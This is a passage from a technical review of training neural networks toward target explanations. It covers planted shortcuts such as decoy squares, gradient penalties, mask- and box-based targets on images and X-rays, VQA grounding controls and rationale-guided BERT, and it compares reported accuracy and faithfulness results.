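With real data, researchers seldom know whether a network uses a shortcut or how well it could predict without one. They can learn both by planting a shortcut. They add a cue, such as a grey square, to the training images so that it matches the label. In the test images, they assign the cue at random or reverse its relation to the label. A network that relies on the cue does well in training but badly in the test, and the size of the drop indicates how much the network relies on the cue.

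Because researchers plant the cue themselves, they know which pixels contain it and can write a correct explanation target without asking an annotator. They can also train a second network on images without the cue and use its accuracy as a benchmark for the corrected network.

### Decoy digits

Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known experiment of this kind in 2017. They put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 had one of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random.

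Ross and colleagues' small network classified 96 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly. With squares added to the images, it reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in training but only 55 per cent in the test. A network that used only the square would score about 10 per cent, so this one still recognised many digits by their shape. When they marked the squares and penalised the input gradients there, test accuracy returned to the level of the network trained without squares.

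Ross and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a table of measurements. Each row joined data on a breast tumour to data on an iris flower, with the type of flower matched to the type of tumour. An ordinary network was 92 per cent accurate on test data with the flower columns and 81 per cent accurate without them. A network trained with a penalty for using those columns did almost equally well in both cases.

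They also tried to correct the digit network without any masks. They trained one network, recorded where its gradients were largest, and trained another with a penalty on gradients in those places. One repetition restored the original accuracy, because the first network's largest gradients were on the squares. Further repetitions penalized more and more of the digit itself, and some of the later networks relied on the squares again, so a person still has to choose among the networks the procedure produces.

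Several groups have repeated the digit experiment. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) tested a stricter penalty. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Experiment | No squares | Squares, labels only | Squares, gradient penalty |
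|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 96 | 55 | about 96 |
| Rieger and colleagues | not given | 60.1 | 99.0 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | 98.8 | 78.9 | 98.8 |
| Ghitu and colleagues | not given | 63.9 | 92.2 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the networks and the details of the squares differ, and Ghitu and colleagues average over groups of images. But the gradient penalty recovered most or all of the lost accuracy every time.

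Retraining on explanations also works on a network that has already learned the shortcut. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put a square in each corner of the images, which lowered accuracy from 98.7 to 72.5 per cent. Fine-tuning with masks for 189 images, or 0.4 per cent of the training data, brought accuracy back to within 1.7 points of the original.

The gradient penalty can also suppress features the network should use. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) tested it on images with the decoy beside the digit, swapping their positions at random so that the network could not simply ignore one part of the image. The penalty reduced the digit's contribution as well as the decoy's, probably because it made the network too smooth overall.

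Ghitu and colleagues address another problem predicted by the theory of jagged functions, that a gradient can be small at a training image but large at a slightly different one. Their method limits how much the gradient can change while the forbidden pixels vary within a set range. Its strictest form raised accuracy on the digits from 92.2 to 97.0 per cent. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 22.4 per cent without a target, 85.4 with the ordinary penalty and 94.7 with the strictest form. On skin images with a planted coloured patch, average accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing between the two labels, to 68.4 with the ordinary penalty and 78.2 with the strictest form.

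They also damaged the masks on purpose. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they kept the network from using useful pixels, while masks that were too small made little difference. With the strict method, removing many of the masks hardly mattered. They advise making masks accurate before collecting more of them. They also warn that if an image contains several shortcuts and the masks cover only some, the network may rely more on the others.

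Friedrich and colleagues found that a target's effect depends on whether it penalises attribution on the wrong region or rewards it on the right one. On clothing images with decoy squares, accuracy was 58.3 per cent without a target and 89.4 per cent with the gradient penalty, which discourages attribution on the squares. The latter was about the same as for a network trained without decoys. A network rewarded for attribution on the shirt can increase it while still using the square, and a method of this kind left accuracy at 58.2 per cent.

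### Crosses and chest X-rays

In all of these tasks, attributions and predictions improved together. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) set out to confirm this pattern on medical images in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, but found that it often did not hold.

Viviano and colleagues began with an artificial task. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell which. A small marker appeared in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. The test images reversed these positions. Success was measured by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. The ordinary network scored 0, as a network that follows the marker would. All the methods that used masks prevented this, though the two gradient penalties trained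 unstably and never reached the best score. Across training runs, networks whose heat maps overlapped more with the crosses also predicted better.

For the X-rays, they planted a correlation rather than an object. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. In training, 90 per cent of the patients with the condition came from the first collection, but in the test only 10 per cent did. The other task was to detect pneumonia, which was similarly correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The permitted region was a large circle for the heart task and boxes drawn around the signs of disease for pneumonia.

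They compared five ways to use the regions:

- Shuffling trains on images whose pixels outside the region are in random order.
- Activation matching makes the network's internal response to the full image resemble its response to the shuffled one.
- The adversarial method pursues the same aim by training a second network to tell the two responses apart.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the region for the difference between the two class scores.
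- The fifth method is the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

The table gives results averaged over ten runs on test images with the reversed correlation. Overlap is the area shared by the region and the strongest input gradients, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
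| Shuffling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, activation matching improved predictions the most and slightly reduced the overlap. GradMask had the best overlap, but its network predicted no better than chance. In the heart task, shuffling gave the highest AUC even though its heat maps more strongly highlighted the patients' shoulders, which the ordinary network already used. The AUC differences in the heart task are small compared with the spread between runs, so the pneumonia results are stronger evidence.

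Viviano and colleagues conclude that heat maps are a poor way to diagnose why a network generalises badly. They suggest that the cause may not be confined to one region of the image. For example, X-rays from two hospitals can differ in contrast everywhere, including inside the permitted region, so no mask can exclude the difference. They also caution that they used small samples and large shifts.

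The last row of the table is weak evidence about gradient penalties in general. An automatic search chose λ between 0.0001 and 10 for each method, and in both tasks it gave the penalty of Ross and colleagues the lowest value allowed, which almost switched the penalty off.

### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

The digits have a shortcut with a clear location and the X-rays have one without, but the two experiments differ in many other ways as well. Dembinsky and colleagues varied the shortcut within a single task. They cut out items from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey clothing images in ten classes, then resized, rotated and placed them at random on photographs from another dataset, CIFAR-10. The network has to name the item of clothing. The shortcut takes one of three forms:

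- a coloured square in the top left corner,
- a background whose subject, such as ships or horses, goes with the class of clothing,
- a colour tint over the whole image.

Each shortcut matches the label with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 in training. One test set keeps that probability. In a second, the shortcut is assigned at random, so it matches the label in 10 per cent of images. Each combination has 20,000 training images, and each test set has 5,000. Dembinsky and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, from random weights and a vision transformer from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs.

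They compared four additions to the training loss:

| Objective | What the network has to do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Classify the object when a uniform colour replaces everything around it |
| Uncertainty | Give every class the same probability when a disc covers the object |
| Invariance | Put little of its attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | Produce an attribution map that resembles the object's outline mask |

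All four use the same object masks. Sufficiency and Uncertainty use them to alter the training images, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the attributions, which Dembinsky and colleagues computed with input gradients.

Constraining the attributions raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Altering the images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Nearly all of this gain came from Sufficiency, since Uncertainty rarely helped. The gains were largest when the shortcut was strongest. With no shortcut in the training data, none of the objectives improved accuracy noticeably.

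Sufficiency worked best for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, because keeping only the object removes both. It worked less well against the tint, which is on the object itself. Attribution constraints have the same problem, because a network can use the tint on the shirt while keeping all its attribution inside the region allowed by the target.

Rieger and colleagues had tested an extreme case of this, giving each digit its own colour in training and inverting the colours in the test. An ordinary network and one with a gradient penalty both scored 0.2 per cent. Their own method, which set the target explanation for single pixels to zero, reached 31.0 per cent. This is well above the 10 per cent expected from guessing but far below what a network can score from the digits' shapes.

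A target inside the network may suit such cues better than a target over pixels. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find a direction in a layer's activations that represents the unwanted concept and penalise the output's attribution to that direction. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. In their version, the background always matched the bird in training. Accuracy on the worst group of test images, such as water birds on land, reached the highest level possible for the task. The penalty lets the network represent the background as long as its answer does not depend on it.

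### Why the attribution constraints did so little

The small gain from Invariance and Alignment is surprising because a gradient penalty recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in the digit experiments. Friedrich and colleagues also tested adding counterexamples to the training data. On decoy clothing, this method scored 87.7 per cent, slightly below the gradient penalty's 89.4 per cent, so altering the data is not always better than constraining the attributions.

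Part of the difference may come from the loss. Ross and colleagues penalise the size of the gradients on the square. Dembinsky and colleagues first scale each attribution map to add up to 1, so their objectives depend on shares of the total attribution. Suppose the total gradient is 1 on the object and 1 outside it, so that half of the attribution is outside. If training raises the gradient on the object to 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the outside share falls to 20 per cent, although the output still responds to the square as before.

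The weight λ may also have been too low. Dembinsky and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 and report that the classification loss was 1 to 100 times as large as the Invariance loss, whereas Ross and colleagues advise making the two terms about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues consider their range sufficient because even small values changed the attributions and larger ones added little. But the attributions can stop changing before the network's behaviour does, so an experiment with larger weights and unscaled gradients would be a fairer test.

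### Testing with the object or the shortcut alone

Dembinsky and colleagues made two more sets of test images to measure how well a network classifies from the object alone and from the shortcut alone, which accuracy on images with random cues does not show. Foreground-only images contain the object on a uniform background. Shortcut-only images contain the square, the photograph or the tint without any clothing, and the cue always indicates the correct class. A network that uses only the shortcut would score 100 per cent on the shortcut-only images and about 10 per cent on the foreground-only images.

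The experiments measure a network's preference by subtracting its shortcut-only accuracy from its foreground-only accuracy. A network that scores 40 per cent on objects and 90 per cent on shortcuts has a preference of −50 points. Both accuracies have to be reported as well, because the preference also rises if the network gets worse on both but loses more on the shortcut. Uncertainty sometimes had this effect.

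Without a target, ResNet18 relied more on the square than on the object at all three strengths of correlation with the label. It relied more on the background or the tint only when the correlation was strong. Of the targets, Sufficiency shifted the network towards the object most reliably, for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

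Sufficiency has an advantage in this test, though, because it trains the network on objects against a uniform background, just like those in the foreground-only images. Some of its improvement on these images may come only from the network's familiarity with them. Familiarity cannot explain its higher accuracy on complete images with random cues, so that result is better evidence that the network changed.

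### Transfer to other attribution methods

If a network has stopped using a shortcut, attribution methods that were not used in training should also show the change. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) makes this argument for text classifiers, on the grounds that if only the trained attributions improve, the network has probably lowered the explanation loss without changing which words it relies on.

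Dembinsky and colleagues computed attributions with six methods. The share of attribution on the object rose for three gradient-based methods: input gradients, integrated gradients, and an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image. It rose less, and less consistently, for three methods that hide parts of the image and measure the effect on the output: occlusion, an approximation of Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many partly hidden images. The weaker result for these three methods fits the small gains in accuracy.

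However, a lack of transfer does not prove that the correction failed. In the digit experiment of Friedrich and colleagues, the gradient penalty cut the attribution on the square from 23 to 0 per cent when measured with input gradients, but only from 60 to 32 per cent with LIME. The network was still as accurate as one that had never seen a square. The remaining 32 per cent therefore reflects either errors in LIME or a sensitivity too weak to change many predictions.

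### Cases in which faithfulness fell

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness with a replacement test similar to the one for XpertAI. They replaced pixels with a uniform colour, 5 per cent at a time, first from the highest attribution down and then from the lowest up, and recorded whether the network still predicted the same class. The score is high if the prediction changes early when the highest-attribution pixels are replaced first and late when the lowest are replaced first. Early steps count far more than late ones; with 20 steps, the eleventh counts an eighth as much as the first.

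Invariance and Alignment improved this score in some settings, mostly for the gradient-based attributions of ResNet18. Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the label 95 per cent of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate on random cues and increased its preference for the object, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. Adding random noise to the pixels instead of replacing them led to similar conclusions.

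Combining all four objectives produced an even clearer conflict. With a square that matched the label 95 per cent of the time, accuracy rose on random cues and on the foreground alone, accuracy on the shortcut alone fell, and the heat maps moved onto the clothing, but faithfulness still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations changed more than the network did. If a network used to depend almost entirely on the square and now depends on it a little, a heat map that doesn't highlight the square is closer to what people want but omits part of what the network does.

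The original network's heat maps could score well on faithfulness just by highlighting the square. A bad network can therefore have a high faithfulness score, and the score can fall when the network improves.

### Why a successful correction can lower test accuracy

Several objectives raised accuracy on test images with random cues but lowered it, or left it unchanged, on test images with the same shortcut as the training data. A simple model shows that this can be a consequence of successful retraining rather than a trade-off for a better explanation.

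Suppose that a network decides a share s of the images by the shortcut and the rest by the object. The object gives the right answer with probability a, and the shortcut matches the label in the test data with probability q. The accuracy is then

s · q + (1 − s) · a

Let a be 0.85, and let retraining reduce s from 0.6 to 0.2. The effect depends on the test set:

| Shortcut matches the label in | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
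|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of test images | 91% | 87% | −4 |
| 80% | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| 50% | 64% | 78% | +14 |
| 10% (random) | 40% | 70% | +30 |

The network is the same in every row. The correction lowers accuracy when the shortcut is more reliable than the object in the test data, and raises it when the shortcut is less reliable. Someone who tolerates a loss of at most 2 percentage points on data like those in the first row would reject a correction that gains 30 points in the last row.

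By the same formula, the 55 per cent that Ross and colleagues measured on decoy digits corresponds to a network that relies on the square in just under half of the images. Real networks can also combine both cues in the same image and be more accurate than with either alone. Correcting such a network may reduce its accuracy on data like the training data even when the shortcut is less reliable than the object.

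In an additional experiment, Viviano and colleagues tested each network on X-rays with the same correlation as in training and on X-rays with the reverse correlation. For enlarged hearts, shuffling the pixels outside the region lowered AUC from 0.96 to 0.93 on the first set but raised it from 0.64 to 0.78 on the second. GradMask raised AUC on both sets, from 0.96 to 0.98 and from 0.64 to 0.74.

Some losses in accuracy are harmful, though. When Viviano and colleagues trained and tested on pneumonia images with no planted correlation, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.76. Activation matching lowered it to 0.60 and shuffling to 0.50. With no planted shortcut to lose, these methods must have removed useful information, perhaps because the boxes around the signs of disease left out too much. A test set in which the shortcut carries no information can distinguish losing a shortcut from losing useful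 information. If accuracy falls there too, training toward the target has removed useful information.

### Choosing λ and the limits of the benchmark

The choice of λ has the same problem. Dembinsky and colleagues trained each network with five values of λ, and their main results use the value with the highest accuracy on the test images with random cues. (An appendix describes tuning on the validation set.) This compares the objectives at their best tested settings, but it uses information that a practitioner who doesn't know the shortcut would not have. Picking the best of five results on the test data also makes gains look slightly larger than they are, which matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

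They also chose λ by other criteria, such as the share of attribution on the object. This sometimes changed which objective looked best, and improving one measure did not reliably improve the others. Viviano and colleagues recommend validation images from a different source, such as another hospital, where the shortcut is unlikely to work in the same way. This doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

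The vision transformer led to the same broad conclusions as ResNet18, although it started out more accurate and so had less room to improve. Its faithfulness scores started lower in several settings and rose more often. Still, the images are synthetic, and real shortcuts are rarely so easy to separate from the task. Dembinsky and colleagues used only input gradients to guide training. They also took the weights for the combined objective from the separate experiments instead of tuning them together, so the results may understate what the combination can do.

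They still expect attribution constraints to be useful when the target follows from the causes of the label, as with the physical stress around a crack tip. An object mask is a much cruder target. It gives a T-shirt's sleeves and middle the same value, although the sleeves are the main difference between a T-shirt and a pullover.

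## Experiments with regions marked by people or segmentation models

Unless researchers planted a shortcut in the data themselves, they don't know exactly which parts of a photograph, medical scan or text a good model should use. They instead use an annotation as the target, such as a box around an object, an outline from a segmentation model or a list of important words. Matching the annotation doesn't guarantee that the network uses everything it should, because the annotator may have left something out. Gains in accuracy are also harder to interpret, because an extra loss term can improve a network even if the target contains no useful information.

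### Boxes around objects in photographs

In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used boxes as targets on two standard photo collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. The network has to name every kind of object in a picture, and the target for each kind is the area inside its boxes. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, and learned the labels and the targets together during fine-tuning.

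Two of the four explanation losses they compared stood out. The Energy loss treats the boxes as a permitted region and maximises

(positive attribution inside the boxes) / (all positive attribution)

The L₁ loss treats the boxes as a map and penalises every difference between that map and the scaled attributions, so it favours even attribution over the whole box. Each loss did best on the measure closest to its own formula. Energy gave the largest share of attribution inside the boxes, and L₁ gave the best overlap between the boxes and the highlighted area. Rao and colleagues also had exact object outlines for some test images, which they never used in training. Within the boxes, Energy put more of the attribution on the object itself.

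They trained with three values of λ, tested the network after every epoch, and kept each version that no other version beat on all measures. In most of the resulting curves, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, fell as the share of attribution inside the boxes rose.

The trade-off between share and F1 score depended on the type of network. B-cos networks, which are designed so that their explanations follow directly from their computations, reached a share of 71.7 per cent with an F1 score of 79.4 per cent. The best share for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 55.8 per cent, with an F1 score of 69.0 per cent. Some networks improved on both measures, in one case by 7.2 points in share and 1.4 points in F1. That was one of the best results from many configurations, so the small gain in F1 may be partly luck.

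Rao and colleagues attribute the trade-off to context. People often appear next to bicycles in both the training and test photographs, so a network that stops using people as evidence for bicycles has a harder task.

### Few boxes and oversized boxes

Annotation takes time, so Rao and colleagues tested how much is necessary. With boxes for 25 images, or 1 per cent of the VOC training data, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes for 10 per cent of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them.

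Enlarging the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50 per cent hardly affected networks trained with the Energy loss, but it clearly harmed those trained with L₁, which rewards attribution on the added background. A loss that only discourages attribution outside the box is therefore safer when boxes are loose.

A final test used Waterbirds, again with every training bird on its matching background. Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for 1 per cent of the images. In one experiment the network classified the type of bird, and the target was the area inside the box. In the other it classified the background, and the target was the area outside the box.

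The two tasks have identical training labels, because bird and background always match. On test images of water birds on land, any answer that is wrong for one task is right for the other, so the two accuracies can be put on a single scale:

| Training | Answer follows the bird | Answer follows the background |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Energy loss, attribution inside the box | 56.1% | 43.9% |
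| Energy loss, attribution outside the box | 37.2% | 62.8% |

The opposite targets moved the network in opposite directions. A general benefit from adding a loss term could not explain this, so the location of the boxes must have mattered. But the effect is moderate, because the network with the bird target still followed the background in 44 per cent of these images.

### Radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays

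Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, applied a similar target to VinDr-CXR, a collection of over 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each of seven conditions, with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive scans per condition. They started each network from pretrained weights and left all its layers trainable.

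The explanation loss takes the highest-scoring half of the pixels in a Grad-CAM heat map and penalises the fraction of them that lies outside the boxes. Faruqui and Dubey tried seven versions, which differ in the output that Grad-CAM explains, and four weights from 0.25 to 1.

For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the peak validation accuracy was about 1 per cent lower with the target at a weight of 0.25 than without it. With the target, the heat map was concentrated near the boxes instead of spread over much of the scan. The accuracy figure is a rough estimate, because it comes from one condition and one setting, and Faruqui and Dubey appear to have trained only one network per setting. Across all conditions and versions of the loss, median test accuracy stayed about the same as the weight increased. But the mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out,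 so some conditions lost more accuracy than the change in the median would indicate.

The effect on explanation fit depends on how one measures it:

| Measure | As the weight rises from 0.25 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Share of all heat-map intensity inside the boxes | Rises |
| Share of the highest-scoring half of the pixels inside the boxes | Falls |
| Share of boxes with at least 1 per cent of their area highlighted | Falls |

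The second row is surprising because the explanation loss is one minus that share, yet giving the loss more weight lowered the share. One possible reason is the cut-off at half of the pixels. Each pixel is either selected or not, so the loss has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent therefore needs a smooth substitute, and Faruqui and Dubey do not describe one. The cut-off also limits the share. If the boxes cover 10 per cent of a scan, even a perfect heat map can have only 20 per cent of its selected pixels inside them.

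Faruqui and Dubey recommend choosing the weight based on whether doctors want broad coverage of the boxes or a concentrated heat map. But they did not test the networks on scans from another hospital or with the marked areas removed, so the sharper heat maps are evidence that the explanations look plausible, but not that the diagnoses are made for better reasons.

### Masks from a segmentation model or from the network itself

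A segmentation model can outline objects without human help, but it doesn't know which of them matter for the task. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, propose a method called ALIGN, which learns the masks along with the classifier. A small network, the masker, gives every pixel a value M between 0 and 1. With f_y for the predicted probability of the correct class, its main loss is

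[f_y(image · M) − f_y(image · (1 − M)) − 1]²

This term is lowest when the classifier is certain of the right answer from the part of the image the mask keeps, and gives that answer no probability when it sees only the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier, a ResNet-18, first trains for 200 steps without masks. The masker and classifier then train in turns, and the classifier's loss includes the distance between its Grad-CAM map and the current mask.

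Hong and colleagues used VLCS, about 25,000 photographs from four sources, and Terra Incognita, about 11,000 wildlife images from cameras at four locations. To test the masks, they blurred everything outside them and measured the accuracy of classifiers they had already trained. On the VOC2007 part of VLCS, an ordinary classifier scored 80.0 per cent with masks from SAM, a general segmentation model, and 85.9 per cent with ALIGN's masks, so blurring outside SAM's masks had evidently removed information the classifier used.

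That does not yet show that bad masks harm training. To test this, Hong and colleagues replaced the learned masks with SAM's and, as another comparison, with each pixel's brightness, which has no particular connection to the objects. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Source of the images | No mask target | SAM masks | Pixel brightness | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
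| LabelMe | 80.3 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.8 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 |

SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four sources, by more than 2 points on LabelMe and SUN09. This supports the claim that imprecise masks do harm, although Hong and colleagues describe SAM masks in these results as an improvement over no target. Pixel brightness was a better target than SAM masks on every source. On VOC2007 it did as well as the learned masks, so the gain there cannot be attributed to knowing where the objects are.

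Hong and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the heat maps rather than their fit to the masks. In a test that keeps only the highlighted area, ALIGN's heat maps did better on all four sources than heat maps from training without a mask target. In a test that removes that area, they did better on two sources and worse on the other two.

The learned masks also contain no outside knowledge. If the classifier has learned a shortcut during its first 200 steps, such as a grey square that reveals the label, a mask that covers only the square meets the masker's objective very well, because the square is enough for the right answer, the rest of the image is not, and the mask is small. The classifier would then learn to concentrate its attribution on the shortcut.

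Results on unfamiliar images are mixed. Hong and colleagues trained on one source and tested on each of the others, which gave 12 training-test pairs per image collection. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods on 8 of the 12 pairs in VLCS. In Terra Incognita, it was the most accurate on only 1 pair and beat ordinary training on 6.

### ALIGN's generalisation bounds

Hong and colleagues also argue theoretically that good masks help when backgrounds change. They compare models that use the whole image, exactly the object, or only part of the object. Unlike the bounds of Pukdee and colleagues, their argument does not involve the number of labelled examples.

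One of the bounds concerns the change in squared error between the training data S and new data T. It assumes that labels depend on the object in the same way in both, and that labels y and outputs f lie between −1 and 1:

change in error ≤ 4 · |E_T[f] − E_S[f]| + |E_T[y²] − E_S[y²]|

This bound is false, even for the kind of shortcut it is supposed to cover. Suppose half of the images have the label 1 and the rest have −1, and a marker in the background equals the label in S but has the opposite sign in T. A model that outputs the marker has an error of 0 on S and 4 on T. Its average output is 0 on both, and y² is always 1, so the bound implies that the error does not change. The proof does not account for outputs that keep the same average while their relation to the labels reverses. The bound also appears in the version that Hong and colleagues published at AAAI-26.

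A second bound, for cross-entropy, is sound. If changing the background never moves a predicted probability by more than ε, the loss changes by at most ε divided by the smallest predicted probability. With ε = 0.05 and a smallest probability of 0.2, the loss changes by at most 0.25. But the bound assumes that the model responds little to the background, and it does not prove that training towards a mask produces such a model.

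The last result compares the best possible predictions from the whole object and from part of it:

E[(y − E[y | object])²] ≤ E[(y − E[y | part of the object])²]

Leaving out part of the object cannot reduce the lowest achievable error on familiar data, and increases it if that part contains information that the rest of the object does not. Hong and colleagues use this to argue against masks that are too small. The same reasoning applies to the background, since the whole image contains at least as much information as the object, so even a perfect object mask cannot reduce that error. Such a mask can help a network learn from limited data or cope with new backgrounds, but we should expect some loss of accuracy where context is informative, as in the curves of Rao and colleagues.

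### Irrelevant regions that worked just as well

The brightness result raises the question of whether annotations cause the gains credited to them. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this directly. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about a picture. It can often guess from the question alone, for example if most "what colour" questions in the training data have the answer "white". Such guessing works poorly on the VQA-CPv2 dataset because its training and test sets have different answer distributions for each question type.

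Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train the model's gradients to be larger for image regions that people consider relevant. HINT takes these regions from records of where people looked, and SCR from written explanations. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained VQA model separately with importance scores based on these regions, with inverted scores that ranked irrelevant regions highest, and with random scores. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

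| Regions used as the target | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, new in every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The annotations made no difference that statistical tests could detect. For about 90 per cent of the test questions, the model trained on relevant regions and the models trained on the other regions were either both right or both wrong.

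Shrestha and colleagues suggest that every version simply disrupts what the model has memorised about typical answers. Training accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent to between 70 and 76 per cent. To test this explanation, they dropped the regions and added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including the right one, towards zero. Applying this loss to only 1 per cent of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9 per cent. On VQAv2, where typical answers are equally useful in training and testing, HINT and SCR with the relevant regions both lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

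The human regions did improve explanation fit. Correct answers depended most on a relevant region more often than in the control versions, but still in only 30 per cent of cases for HINT and 20 per cent for SCR. The models also became more accurate, but the better fit did not cause this improvement.

Part of the problem may have been the data. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that these models receive features computed from the picture rather than the picture itself. These features often lack the content that people marked, so the models cannot learn to use it. The methods worked much better when Reich and Schultz corrected for this.

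### VisFIS and the case for human regions

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced a method that does depend on the annotation, which scores each region of the picture by its relevance to the question. The method combines four objectives, called Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Invariance and Alignment, which Dembinsky and colleagues later retested on planted shortcuts.

The experiments used three VQA datasets. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact masks. In GQA, the relevant objects come from the programs that generated the questions. For VQA-HAT, people unblurred parts of the pictures to find the answer. The model, UpDn, receives features of objects found by a pretrained detector. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ordinary test questions and, after the slash, on questions with a different distribution of answers.

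| Dataset | Labels only | VisFIS | VisFIS with random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 71.4 / 36.8 | 72.8 / 43.8 | 69.7 / 33.3 |
| GQA | 51.8 / 31.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 49.8 / 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 37.5 / 28.8 | 38.8 / 31.2 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

In all six comparisons, VisFIS improved accuracy and random regions reduced it. VisFIS's gains depend on where the regions are, unlike those from HINT and SCR. In the same tests, most earlier methods did not beat training without annotations.

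Random regions are an unfair control here, because the model may have to answer from pictures that lack the important object. A fairer control is a training objective that hides random parts of the picture without treating them as irrelevant. On the CLEVR-XAI questions with different answers, this objective alone raised accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 points when the same objective was used with human regions, so slightly more than half of the larger gain needed no annotation.

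The model with the best predictions did not match the human scores most closely. The table gives results for CLEVR-XAI. Fit is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Accuracy, different answers | Explanation fit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Alignment (attributions match human scores) | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency (right answer from relevant regions) | 40.9 | 16.3 |
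| All four objectives | 43.8 | 22.7 |

The full method had the highest accuracy but a worse fit than training on labels alone. Across all models, the correlation between accuracy and fit was only 0.14.

Ying and colleagues explain this with faithfulness. They measured it across 4 million predictions by checking how much the model's confidence changed when they kept or removed the regions with the highest attribution. Among predictions with faithful explanations, about 90 per cent were correct when the explanation agreed most with people, compared with about 12 per cent when it agreed least. For unfaithful explanations, agreement with people had almost no relation to accuracy. This makes sense, because an explanation that does not describe what the model used reveals little about whether the model used the right things.

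Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern does not prove that better explanations cause better answers. An easy question about one large object may lead to a correct answer, a faithful explanation and agreement with people, whatever the training method. They also found that once they knew a model's accuracy on ordinary questions, testing whether it used the right regions did not help them predict its accuracy on questions with different answers.

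### Marked words as targets for language models

Targets for text are usually words that annotators highlighted to justify a label. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English posts labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. They trained the attention weights of BERT, a pretrained language model. These weights control how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the post. The target is 1 for marked words and 0 for the others. Because the weights add up to 1, several marked words cannot all reach their target, as with Liu and Avci's toxic words. The model gets closest by spreading its attention evenly over them.

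| Measure | BERT, labels only | BERT with target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Overlap with marked words | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Confidence lost when highlighted words are removed | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| AUC for toxic versus normal posts that mention identity groups | 0.762 | 0.714 |

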